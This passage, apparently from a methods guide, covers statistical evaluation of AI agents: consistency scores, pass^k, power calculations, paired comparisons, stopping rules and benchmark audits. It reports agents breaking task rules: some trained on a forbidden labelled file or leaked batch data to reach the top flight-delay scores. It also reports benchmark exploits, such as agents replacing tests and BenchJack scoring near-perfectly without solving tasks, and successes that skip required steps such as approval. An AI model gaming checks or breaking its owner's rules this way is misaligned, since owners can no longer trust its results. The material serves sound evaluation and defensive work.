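With five runs, a task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds once or four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds two or three times.

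Like the intraclass correlation, this score can fall when an agent improves. An agent that fails every run of every task scores 1, the maximum, while one that succeeds in four out of five runs of every task scores 0.36.

The formula also depends on the number of runs. An agent with even odds on every task should score 0, but with K runs it scores 1/K on average, because a few coin flips often come out uneven. That is 0.2 with five runs and 0.5 with two. Replacing the formula with the following removes the bias, although single tasks can then have negative scores:

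1 − 4 × success rate × (1 − success rate) × K / (K − 1)

Rabanser and colleagues have a good reason to measure consistency separately from accuracy. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their runs. One always fails the same 40% of the tasks, so its owner can find those tasks and send them to a person. The other can fail on any task, so its owner has to check all its work. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a perfectly accurate agent is automatically consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder ones.

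The case supports reporting consistency alongside accuracy, but not ranking agents by consistency. A simpler report would give the shares of tasks that an agent always, sometimes and never solves. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra always solves 46% of tasks, sometimes solves 25% and never solves 29%. The corresponding shares for Kimi K3 are 13%, 80% and 6%.

### Did reliability improve less than accuracy?

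Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study. Others include whether an agent takes similar actions each time, whether it copes with reworded instructions and failing tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, the test for assistants with tools, and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. The team left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Including them could have inflated the consistency scores, since an agent that fails a task every time because the answer key is wrong would count as perfectly consistent.

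Accuracy rose substantially over these two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Models' estimates of their own chance of being right became more accurate, but outcome consistency stayed low and did not reliably improve on both benchmarks.

Some of the gap may come from how the team built the score. When a newer model begins to solve tasks that older ones always failed, its consistency on those tasks falls before it rises. This can't explain much of the result, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Most models also already scored close to the maximum on coping with failing tools and changed data formats, so those parts of the score had little room to improve.

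Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But the formula also gives a high consistency score to a model that reliably fails, which could explain the small models' scores. Comparing models only on tasks that both sometimes solve would help to separate the two explanations.

Repeating a task word for word also leaves out much of what varies in real use. Rabanser and colleagues found that sensitivity to rewording differed greatly between models. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined pass^k with reworded requests and deliberate tool faults on 20 tasks. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections added. Each configuration had only two runs, so the study can estimate pass^2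 but not pass^k for larger k.

### Best, worst and good enough

For progress scores, an evaluator can measure the best score among k runs, as MaxProgressRate@k does, instead of whether any of them succeeds. The counterpart of pass^k is the worst score among k runs. To estimate either from n runs, the evaluator takes every set of k runs, finds the best or worst score in each, and averages the results. Because k stays fixed, agents with different numbers of runs remain comparable.

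Agents B and C from the first section each attempted a task with ten subgoals five times. B reached 5, 8, 7, 6 and 9 subgoals, and C reached 10, 4, 8, 10 and 3. Their ten possible pairs of runs give:

| Measure | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 7 |
| Best of two runs | 8 | 9 |
| Worst of two runs | 6 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one of two runs finishes | 0% | 70% |
| Chance that both of two runs reach at least five subgoals | 100% | 30% |

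C is better for someone who can try twice and keep the better result, and B is better for someone who needs every run to get at least halfway.

The last two rows use a threshold. The evaluator counts a run as a success if its score reaches the threshold, then applies the ordinary formulas for pass@k and pass^k. The score can also be an amount of money. For example, the evaluator can estimate the chance that a simulated business at least keeps its starting capital in all k runs. The evaluator should choose the threshold based on what the owner needs, before seeing the scores. With a threshold of eight subgoals instead of five, C would have the better chance of passing in both runs (30% against 10%).

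The best result from k runs is meaningful only if someone can use the best run and discard the others. A developer can do this with five drafts of a program, but a shop owner cannot do it with a year of business, which happens only once.

### Attempts that carry memory forward

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent, but some agents keep notes from one attempt to the next. In the Reflexion method, an agent that fails writes a diagnosis of the failure and reads it before trying again. The agent's third attempt then depends on its first two, so no single success probability p applies to all attempts, and averaging over all sets of k runs would mix first attempts with later, better-informed ones. The evaluator should instead report the share of tasks solved by the first attempt, the second, and so on.

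The rise in that share still reflects both memory and extra tries, because an agent with no memory also solves more tasks when it gets more tries. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by giving agents with and without memory up to six attempts at each task. Both versions share the same first attempt. If it fails, one continues with its notes and the other starts again without them, so any later difference measures what the notes contributed.

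The notes did not always help. With six attempts on WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano had a success rate of 39% with plain retries and 55% with Reflexion, while the rate for GLM-4.7-FlashX fell from 50% to 46%. The 95% interval for the gain is 8 to 25 percentage points, but the loss could be due to chance. Two other memory methods also did better than plain retries in some of the six combinations of model and benchmark and worse in others.

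In another ALFWorld experiment, Bai and colleagues varied how often GPT-4o mini saw its notes. After six attempts, it had solved 74.6% of the games without notes, 76.1% when it always saw them, and 81.3% when it saw them before about three quarters of its later attempts. When it always saw its notes, it solved 15 games that it had missed without them, but missed 13 that it had solved without them. A wrong diagnosis in the notes can keep an agent repeating the same failing approach, whereas an agent that starts fresh may try a different one.

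The team's own method uses a language model to divide the remaining attempts between promising and untried approaches. It outperformed plain retries by 1.6 to 17 points in all six combinations, although the two GLM results could be due to chance. These results are informative because they compare methods, and calling any of them pass@6 would hide that comparison.

### Reliability on longer tasks

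Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, and repeated runs multiply those chances. In the chain of equal steps, the chance of completing n steps in all of k runs is q^(n × k), so requiring success in twice as many runs lowers that chance as much as doubling the task's length. The agent in the earlier example, which passes each step 98% of the time, completes a 5-step task in 90% of runs and a 34-step task in 50%. Its pass^8 is 45% on the shorter task and 0.4% on the longer one.

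Khanal and colleagues tested ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks, three times each. They sorted the tasks into four equal groups by how long people need:

| Human time | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

The decline depends heavily on the kind of work. The study also scores partial credit, measured as the weighted share of subtasks completed. From the shortest to the longest tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length, so human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent has to get right.

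The models' ranking also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but came fourth on the longest (66.7%), behind three models that stayed near or above 80%. The share of its runs that ended before it completed a single subtask rose from 1% to 25%, so those failures did not come from errors building up over a long chain.

The study defines its "reliability decay curve" in terms of pass^k, but its tables by task length give only pass@1. The tables show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not how much less repeatable their successes are. Each task was run three times, so the data would allow an estimate of pass^3 for every group.

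Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than it would over a chain of independent steps, but eight of the ten models did better than their calculation predicts on the third group of tasks. The calculation treats these tasks as four times as long as those in the first group. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the first group, so it should have succeeded on 0.758^4, or 33%, of the third, but it managed only 22.2%. The factor of four is also doubtful, since tasks in the third group take people 30 minutes to 2 hours, at least six times as long as those in the first, which take up to 5 minutes.

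## Comparing agents and choosing the number of runs

A developer who changes an agent usually wants to know whether the new version is better. The number of runs needed to find out depends on how much the scores vary from run to run and on the smallest improvement that would matter.

### Deriving the number of runs

Suppose an evaluator gets n scores for each of two agents, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each average then has a standard error of σ/√n, and the gap between the two averages has a larger one:

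standard error of the gap = σ√(2/n)

The evaluator reports a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 of these standard errors from zero. If the agents are equally good, this happens 5% of the time, which is called the *significance level*. If one agent is really better by δ, the observed gap varies around δ, and 80% of the time it is above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power, that lower point has to reach the threshold:

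δ − 0.84 standard errors = 1.96 standard errors

So δ must equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

This is about 16σ²/δ² for each agent, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues applied the formula to their software tests, where one score is the result of a complete pass through 500 tasks. The columns use the lowest, median and highest σ that they observed:

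| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 passes | 9 passes | 13 passes |
| 5 points | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |

At the median σ, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Nine passes for each of two agents add up to 9,000 runs.

The smallest numbers of passes in the table are enough only if the evaluator already knows σ, since one pass gives no estimate of it and two give a very poor one. Even an estimate from ten passes is so uncertain that where the table lists 9 passes, the number needed could be anywhere from 5 to 30.

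A study with too few runs also exaggerates the gains it finds. With one pass per agent and a σ of 1.5 points, the observed gap has to exceed 4.2 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, the observed gain passes that threshold only about 16% of the time, and when it does, it is more than twice the true gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites this kind of exaggeration in advising developers to calculate statistical power before they run anything.

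### What σ covers

In this calculation, σ is the spread of the whole benchmark's score when one agent repeats the same 500 tasks. It includes everything that changed between passes, such as token sampling and server behavior, but not the choice of tasks, which stayed the same. If the 500 tasks happen to suit one agent, they suit it in every pass. Nine passes can therefore show that an agent is better on these tasks, but not that it would be better on 500 others.

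This σ also depends on the number of tasks. With only 50 tasks of the same kind, it would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take 89 passes instead of 9. The total number of runs per agent would hardly change (4,450 instead of 4,500).

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

An evaluator who wants to generalize to other tasks of the same kind has to allow for differences in difficulty between tasks. Much of that variation cancels out of the comparison if both agents attempt the same tasks. In this invented example, agents D and E each attempt the same five tasks once, and both use the same environment seed on a given task. Each score is the number of subgoals reached out of ten.

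| Task | D | E | E − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

An unpaired comparison treats the two agents' scores as separate samples. Their variances are 10 and 10.7, so the gap between the means has a standard error of √((10 + 10.7)/5) = 2.0. Its 95% interval runs from −3.5 to 5.9, which includes zero. A paired comparison uses only the differences in the last column. Their standard deviation is 0.84, so their mean has a standard error of 0.84/√5 = 0.37 and a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.2. This interval excludes zero, so E is probably better.

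Miller gives the general formula for the average scores of agents A and B:

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If the two variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap. (Miller states a reduction of one third, but the formula gives half.) Miller calls the reduction "free" because different models tend to do badly on the same questions.

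### When shared seeds stop helping

Sharing a seed can likewise cancel random variation in the environment. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using the same 22 seeds for both. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when the same results were treated as independent.

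Sharma's seeds controlled all the randomness, including how the simulated government learned its policy. Seeding an agent's environment usually leaves the language model's sampling random, so it removes less of the variance. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much it removes by running a small model eight times under each of eight schedules of random tool faults in a simulated back office. Before training, the schedule accounted for 33 to 38% of the variance in success. If two runs share a schedule, the variance of the difference between their results falls by the same percentage, so an evaluator without shared schedules would need about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many runs for the same precision. However, these runs all came from one agent. Two different agents may respond differently to the same fault, in which case sharing schedules would reduce the variance less.

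Runs that share a seed can also stop matching once the agents act differently, as in the simulated shop where one extra sale changed every later event. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, propose fixing this by calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of the event. As a check, they suggest adding a change that uses random numbers but has no other effect, such as a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic, and seeing whether the results stay the same.

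Sakib uses this remedy and makes each fault depend on the tool, the record and how many times the agent has tried that combination, so an agent can't avoid an outage by rewording its request. But an agent that never calls the broken tool isn't affected by the outage, and two agents that have changed the database differently may face quite different problems afterwards. As their runs diverge, the correlation due to the seed can fall to zero, so that sharing the seed has no benefit. A negative correlation would make the comparison less precise. Pairing by task can still help, because a hard task is usually hard for both agents.

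### Counting the tasks that improve and get worse

Pass-or-fail results need slightly different tests. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop-computer work, and compared settings in two ways.

The *McNemar test* looks at whether an agent solves a task in all three runs. If b tasks gain this status under the new setting and c tasks lose it, the test statistic is:

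(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 30 tasks improve and 10 get worse, the statistic is 20²/40 = 10, which is significant. If 70 improve and 50 get worse, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the statistic is 3.3, which is not significant. The paper's tables report only the net change, b − c, so a reader can't recalculate the test from them.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses the change in the number of successes on each task, so it also counts an improvement from one success to two. It leaves out tasks with no change, ranks the remaining changes by size, and adds up the ranks of the improvements. An unusually high or low total indicates a difference between the agents.

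The two tests can give different results. When the team rewrote the instructions to state exactly what the grader would check, Kimi 2.5's success rate rose from 50.8% to 55.5%. This increase was significant on the Wilcoxon test but not on the McNemar test, because the net gain in tasks solved on every run was only nine. GPT-5's improvement was significant on both tests, with a net gain of 48 tasks.

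In another experiment, the team made cosmetic changes to the desktop, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently solved 20 fewer tasks. The comparison probably understates the effect, because one of the three runs in the "perturbed" group was an ordinary run carried over from the baseline.

A McNemar test has little power if the agents rarely disagree. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared scaffolds on 45 hard tasks, and changing the scaffold changed the result on about 13% of them, or roughly six tasks. With fewer than six disagreements, the result is not significant even if every disagreement favors the same scaffold. The test would not have had 80% power to detect any difference, however large. With 447 tasks, the study could detect a difference of 5.2 points.

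These tests also assume that tasks are independent, which is false if something affects a whole pass, such as a fault in the hosting service. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), one model's average over the same 200 cases ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 across three passes, so the study also ran a test that treated each pass as a single result. With three passes per side, such a test detects only large differences, but it avoids counting one bad pass as 200 independent results.

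### 312 runs of one flight-delay task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in much more depth. An agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight fields such as the airline and route. The agent can change the training code and run up to 40 experiments. The evaluators then score the finished program on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and the original program scores 0.7148.

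They combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The means and standard deviations below leave out ten runs that broke the task's rules.

| Scaffold and model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Rule-breaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 3 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0 |
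| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 1 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 5 |
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0 |

The median standard deviation was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings' means were 0.0095 apart. Some of the differences are probably real, because chance would typically spread the means of six equally good pairings over about 0.004. But a few runs aren't enough to detect such differences reliably. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from two pairings on the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

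By the power formula, detecting the full 0.0095 gap would take about 20 runs per pairing, and detecting the widest gap between two scaffolds on the same model (0.0053) would take about 66. These estimates are optimistic because the researchers chose the widest gaps after seeing the results. An evaluator planning a study should instead base the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

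The design could detect larger effects. When the researchers replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in a further 156 runs, the average score rose by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. With only one run of each model, however, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

### The seven highest scores broke the rules

Five of the ten rule-breaking runs trained their program on a labelled file that the agent was supposed to use only for checking its progress. Four of those five came from Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. The other five rule-breaking runs calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring, so the prediction for one flight depended on which others were in the batch. The seven highest scores in the study came from these ten runs. Removing the ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

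None of the agents had seen the hidden flights. The labelled file came from the same year as those flights, so training on it may have improved the predictions. But the rules forbade this, and an owner who set such rules would not want the resulting program.

The seven runs with violations hardly affect the comparison of averages, since the gap between the best and worst pairings is 0.0098 with them and 0.0095 without them. They matter much more to someone who keeps only the best result. If that person drew ten of the 312 runs at random, the highest score would come from one of the seven at least 20% of the time.

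The researchers found the violations by tracing how each program used the data and then reading the code that the traces flagged. They could have missed kinds of violations that the tracing was not designed to detect. They recommend preventing violations where possible, for example by letting agents submit predictions for scoring without giving them the labels.

### Picking a product and ranking agents

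A few attempts are enough to find a better program once rule-breaking programs are removed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the recorded runs to calculate the results of several attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules and keeping the one with the best score on the labelled file. The median score on the hidden flights was 0.7412 with one attempt, 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. Ten attempts cost roughly $8 at list prices, not counting the work of checking the code.

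Three attempts can thus improve the product by 0.0081, even though three runs per agent are too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.0053 between scaffolds. Picking a program requires only an accurate score for each finished program, which a large test file provides. To rank agents, however, we have to estimate how good each agent's future programs will be on average, and three runs are a small sample for that.

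A buyer who will always make ten attempts should compare agents on their best acceptable result from ten attempts instead of their average result. Estimating that best result reliably takes far more than ten runs of each agent.

The benefit of picking the best attempt also depends on how well the selection data match future use. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the gain from three attempts shrank from 0.0081 to 0.0022, and the agents' average improvement over the original program fell by two thirds.

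### How far one task generalises

The 52 runs of each pairing measure performance on this task only. Even here, the ranking of the scaffolds depended on the model. OpenCode came first with GLM-5.3 Flash and last with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and pi did the opposite. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed this pattern only after the runs, so they treat it as a hypothesis to test.

They expect the same phenomena on other tasks, but not necessarily of the same size. That seems right, because the probability of a wrong ranking depends on the gap between agents relative to the run-to-run spread, and another task could easily change both. A task that every agent finishes perfectly would have no spread, while a simulated business could have far more than the study found. The study is strong evidence that three runs *can* be far too few, and its method is easy to copy. A developer can run a pilot on their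 own task, estimate σ and put it into the power formula.

### Many comparisons

At the 5% level, one test of two equally good agents has a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Leaderboards involve many more tests, since 13 agents form 78 pairs.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten tests has a threshold of 0.5%. The *Holm correction* is less strict but still limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the smallest must be below 5%/10, the next below 5%/9, and so on. The first p-value that misses its threshold and all larger ones count as not significant.

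Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which compares 78 pairs, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 2.80 standard errors for a single test but 4.26 at the strictest level of the Holm correction. Detecting the same difference at that level would take 2.3 times as many tasks. An evaluator with one main question can avoid this loss of power by naming that comparison before the study and calling all the others exploratory.

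In their tables, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare 24 settings with their baselines, using two tests per setting, each at the 5% level. If none of the changes had any effect, about 2 or 3 of the 48 tests would be significant by chance. They report 32 significant results, so most of the effects are probably real, but a single marginal result could easily be a false positive.

A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the tests that the evaluator includes in it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the pi scaffold gained more from the larger GLM model than the other two scaffolds did, and the difference remained significant after a Holm correction for the three pairs of scaffolds. They point out that the correction doesn't account for their decision to look for this pattern after seeing earlier results.

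### More tasks or more runs

A fixed budget can pay for many tasks or for many runs of a few tasks. For a paired comparison with N tasks and K runs per agent on each, the variance formula from the earlier section becomes:

variance of the gap = (variance of the true gap across tasks + sum of the agents' run-to-run variances / K) / N

Suppose each agent gets 500 runs, each has a run-to-run variance of 0.10, and the true gap between them has a variance of 0.05 across tasks. The table shows the smallest difference in success rate that the study can detect with 80% power:

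| Design | For other tasks of the kind | For these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 6.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 8.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 10.5 points | 5.6 points |

As with a single agent's average, spreading the runs over more tasks helps only if the results have to apply to other tasks.

The plan for *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) did not account for this distinction. From a pilot, the researchers calculated that they needed 55 pairs of results per model to compare scores, and the plan recommended running each of the 36 tasks twice, for 72 pairs. The final analysis treated the task as the unit, so its power depended on the 36 tasks and the planned power no longer applied.

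Repeats can also be a poor use of money when most of the variation doesn't come from noise in the tests. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models rewrote their own scaffolds in 27 series of attempts, and the improvement varied greatly between series. The smallest average gain the study could detect was about 6.7 points. Under one assumption about the noise, unlimited repeats would have lowered this only to about 5.9. Running every version ten times instead of once would have cost another $145,000. If the tests were noisier than assumed, repeats would have helped much more, so a small pilot of repeated tests would be worth paying for first.

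### Stopping when the result looks good

Evaluators often check the results as they arrive and stop once the difference is significant. This produces too many false positives, because each check is another chance for a random difference to cross the significance threshold. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator checks after each of five equal batches of runs, the chance of reporting a difference at some point is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. The reported difference also tends to be too large, because the evaluator is most likely to stop when random variation has increased it.

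The simplest safeguard is to choose the number of runs in advance and analyze the results once. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop early can instead set a stricter threshold for each check. With five planned checks, requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The study then needs about a fifth more runs if it continues to the last check, but it can stop much sooner if one agent is far better.

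The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) describes "anytime-valid" tests, which don't require a fixed schedule. Evaluators can check after every result because the threshold is set high enough to allow for unlimited checks. The number of runs saved depends on how close the agents are in performance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point can vary between studies, and that evaluators still have to decide in advance how large a gap they care about.

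An evaluator can also stop adding runs once the estimate is precise enough, whichever agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian version of this rule and argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection. That is true given the evaluator's starting beliefs and model of the data, but an evaluator who keeps adding runs until a Bayesian interval excludes zero will still report more false differences between equal agents than one who checks the interval only once. Stopping on precision largely avoids this problem because the interval's width depends much less on which agent is ahead.

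If the easy tasks come first, an evaluation that stops early will overestimate the success rate. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that Inspect, a widely used evaluation program, can shuffle the tasks but doesn't do so by default. A model that changes during the test can also invalidate the stopping decision.

A developer who has already peeked can still use the results as a pilot to estimate σ and calculate n. The developer can then start again with new runs and leave the old ones out of the final comparison.

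## Designing an evaluation and reporting its results

An evaluator who has already seen the results can always find a reason to add runs, drop an awkward task or switch to another score. It is safer to make these choices before the runs that count. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent, F, can process employees' expense claims unsupervised. An evaluator could go through these steps in order:

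1. State the question and the decision that depends on it. The company will receive new claims, so the result has to apply to claims outside the test, and F has to get them right every time.
2. Choose the success check and the progress score. Here, a run succeeds if the accounts contain the correct payment and no other change, and progress is the share of required entries that are correct.
3. Test both with agents that should fail, such as one that does nothing and one that tries to cheat.
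4. Fix the model version, the scaffold and the budget, and decide how to treat runs that crash.
5. Run a pilot to estimate the variances and the cost per run, and read its logs for faults.
6. Set the number of tasks and runs, using the formulas from the earlier sections.
7. Analyze the results as planned, and label any other comparison exploratory.

Suppose the pilot gives a between-task variance of 0.16, a run-to-run variance of 0.10 and a cost of $4 per run, and the company can spend about $400. The standard error for new claims would be 5.1 points with 100 tasks and one run each, and 9.5 points with 20 tasks and five runs each. But if new tasks took as long to write as TheAgentCompany's, about 17 hours each, the 80 extra tasks would take 1,360 hours. With one run per task, the evaluator also couldn't tell which claims F gets right every time. The evaluator therefore chooses 20 tasks and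 five runs of each.

### An agent that does nothing

Skipping the third step can ruin an evaluation. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty replies passed because 38% of the tasks ask for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for those tasks the grader only checks that the database is unchanged.

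Repeated runs would not have revealed this fault, because the empty agent passes the same tasks every time. Its pass^8 is therefore also 38%, which is higher than many real agents would get.

Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into a checklist with three parts. *Task validity* means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means the checker reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The third part covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty, baselines and known faults. The team collected 17 benchmarks, most of them in use at leading AI companies, and assessed ten in depth. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

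| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can replace the tests | Up to 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, before repair | Checker looks for a command, not its effect | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | 28 points too low |

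The paper reports errors of up to 100% in relative terms. SWE-Lancer is the clearest example, since an agent could get a perfect score without solving any of the tasks. Not all of these figures apply to every agent, because an agent that never touches the tests gains nothing from being able to replace them.

A do-nothing agent also can't reveal the opposite fault, a task that nobody can pass. To find such tasks, the checklist recommends an automatic solver that completes each task by a known route. The do-nothing agent should score 0% and the solver 100%.

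The pilot can reveal other faults. An easy task that agents always fail may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific machine-learning problems, reports how its own design compares with the checklist. Its pilot exposed shortcuts that the team then closed, and a separate agent now computes the scores on data that the tested agent can't reach. The paper lists the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main remaining gap.

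### Later audits

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs that Bjarnason and colleagues used. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs each. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In one, the tests require a function to have a particular name that the instructions never mention.

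About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. The true share may be higher, because the review left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, some of which may have tests that are too lenient. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and human engineers counted 249 in another. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little,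 so an incomplete fix can pass.

Language models can now audit benchmarks cheaply. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, checker and software setup. They found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, all of which its creators confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark before release. For example, one task's instructions required chemical structures in a standard text code, but the checker searched for drug names. On a set of 50 biology tasks, five models together identified 83.3% of the faults that human experts had found, and the audit cost less than $15.

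Evaluations need a separate check for cheating. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the work. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. A high score alone therefore can't rule out cheating, though this doesn't mean that published scores on those benchmarks came from it. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

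Even a secure check of the final state can miss how the agent got there. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the right end state but broke the required procedure. Agent F, for example, could pay the correct amount without getting the manager's approval, so if the company cares about approval, the success check has to include it.

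### Runs that crash, time out or are blocked

Some runs end for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. The evaluator needs a rule for each kind before seeing any scores:

| What ended the run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent used up its budget | Count as a failure |
| The agent broke its own environment | Count as a failure |
| The evaluator's server failed | Repeat, and report how many |
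| The provider's safety filter blocked the run | Depends on the question, so report separately as well |

Repeating a run because of a fault is fair only if the fault would have occurred whatever the agent did. Rerunning failures just because they look suspicious inflates the score. If an agent succeeds half the time and the evaluator reruns one in five of its failures, the reported success rate rises from 50% to 55%.

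Leaving out crashed runs can also distort the average. If servers fail at random times, long runs are more likely to crash, so the hardest tasks may lose the most runs. Calculating each task's success rate first, then averaging across tasks, keeps those tasks from counting less. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting when a service becomes unavailable during a test and stopping the evaluation, so that it doesn't silently record failures.

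Blocked runs are the hardest to handle. For BALROG, Paglieri and colleagues planned 60 TextWorld runs per model, but Google's service often blocked requests to the two Gemini models because its filter flagged harmless game text as unsafe. The team could not complete the set and recorded 0% for both models, with an error bar of zero.

The table below recalculates the overall averages without TextWorld:

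| Model | All six games | Without TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.9% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.2% |

Dropping TextWorld halves Gemini's distance from the leader. It also removes nearly all of Claude's and GPT-4o's lead over Llama, because those two models did best at the game. Neither column compares all four models fairly. A range would be more informative. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored anywhere from 0% to Claude's 42% on TextWorld, its overall average would be between 21% and 28%.

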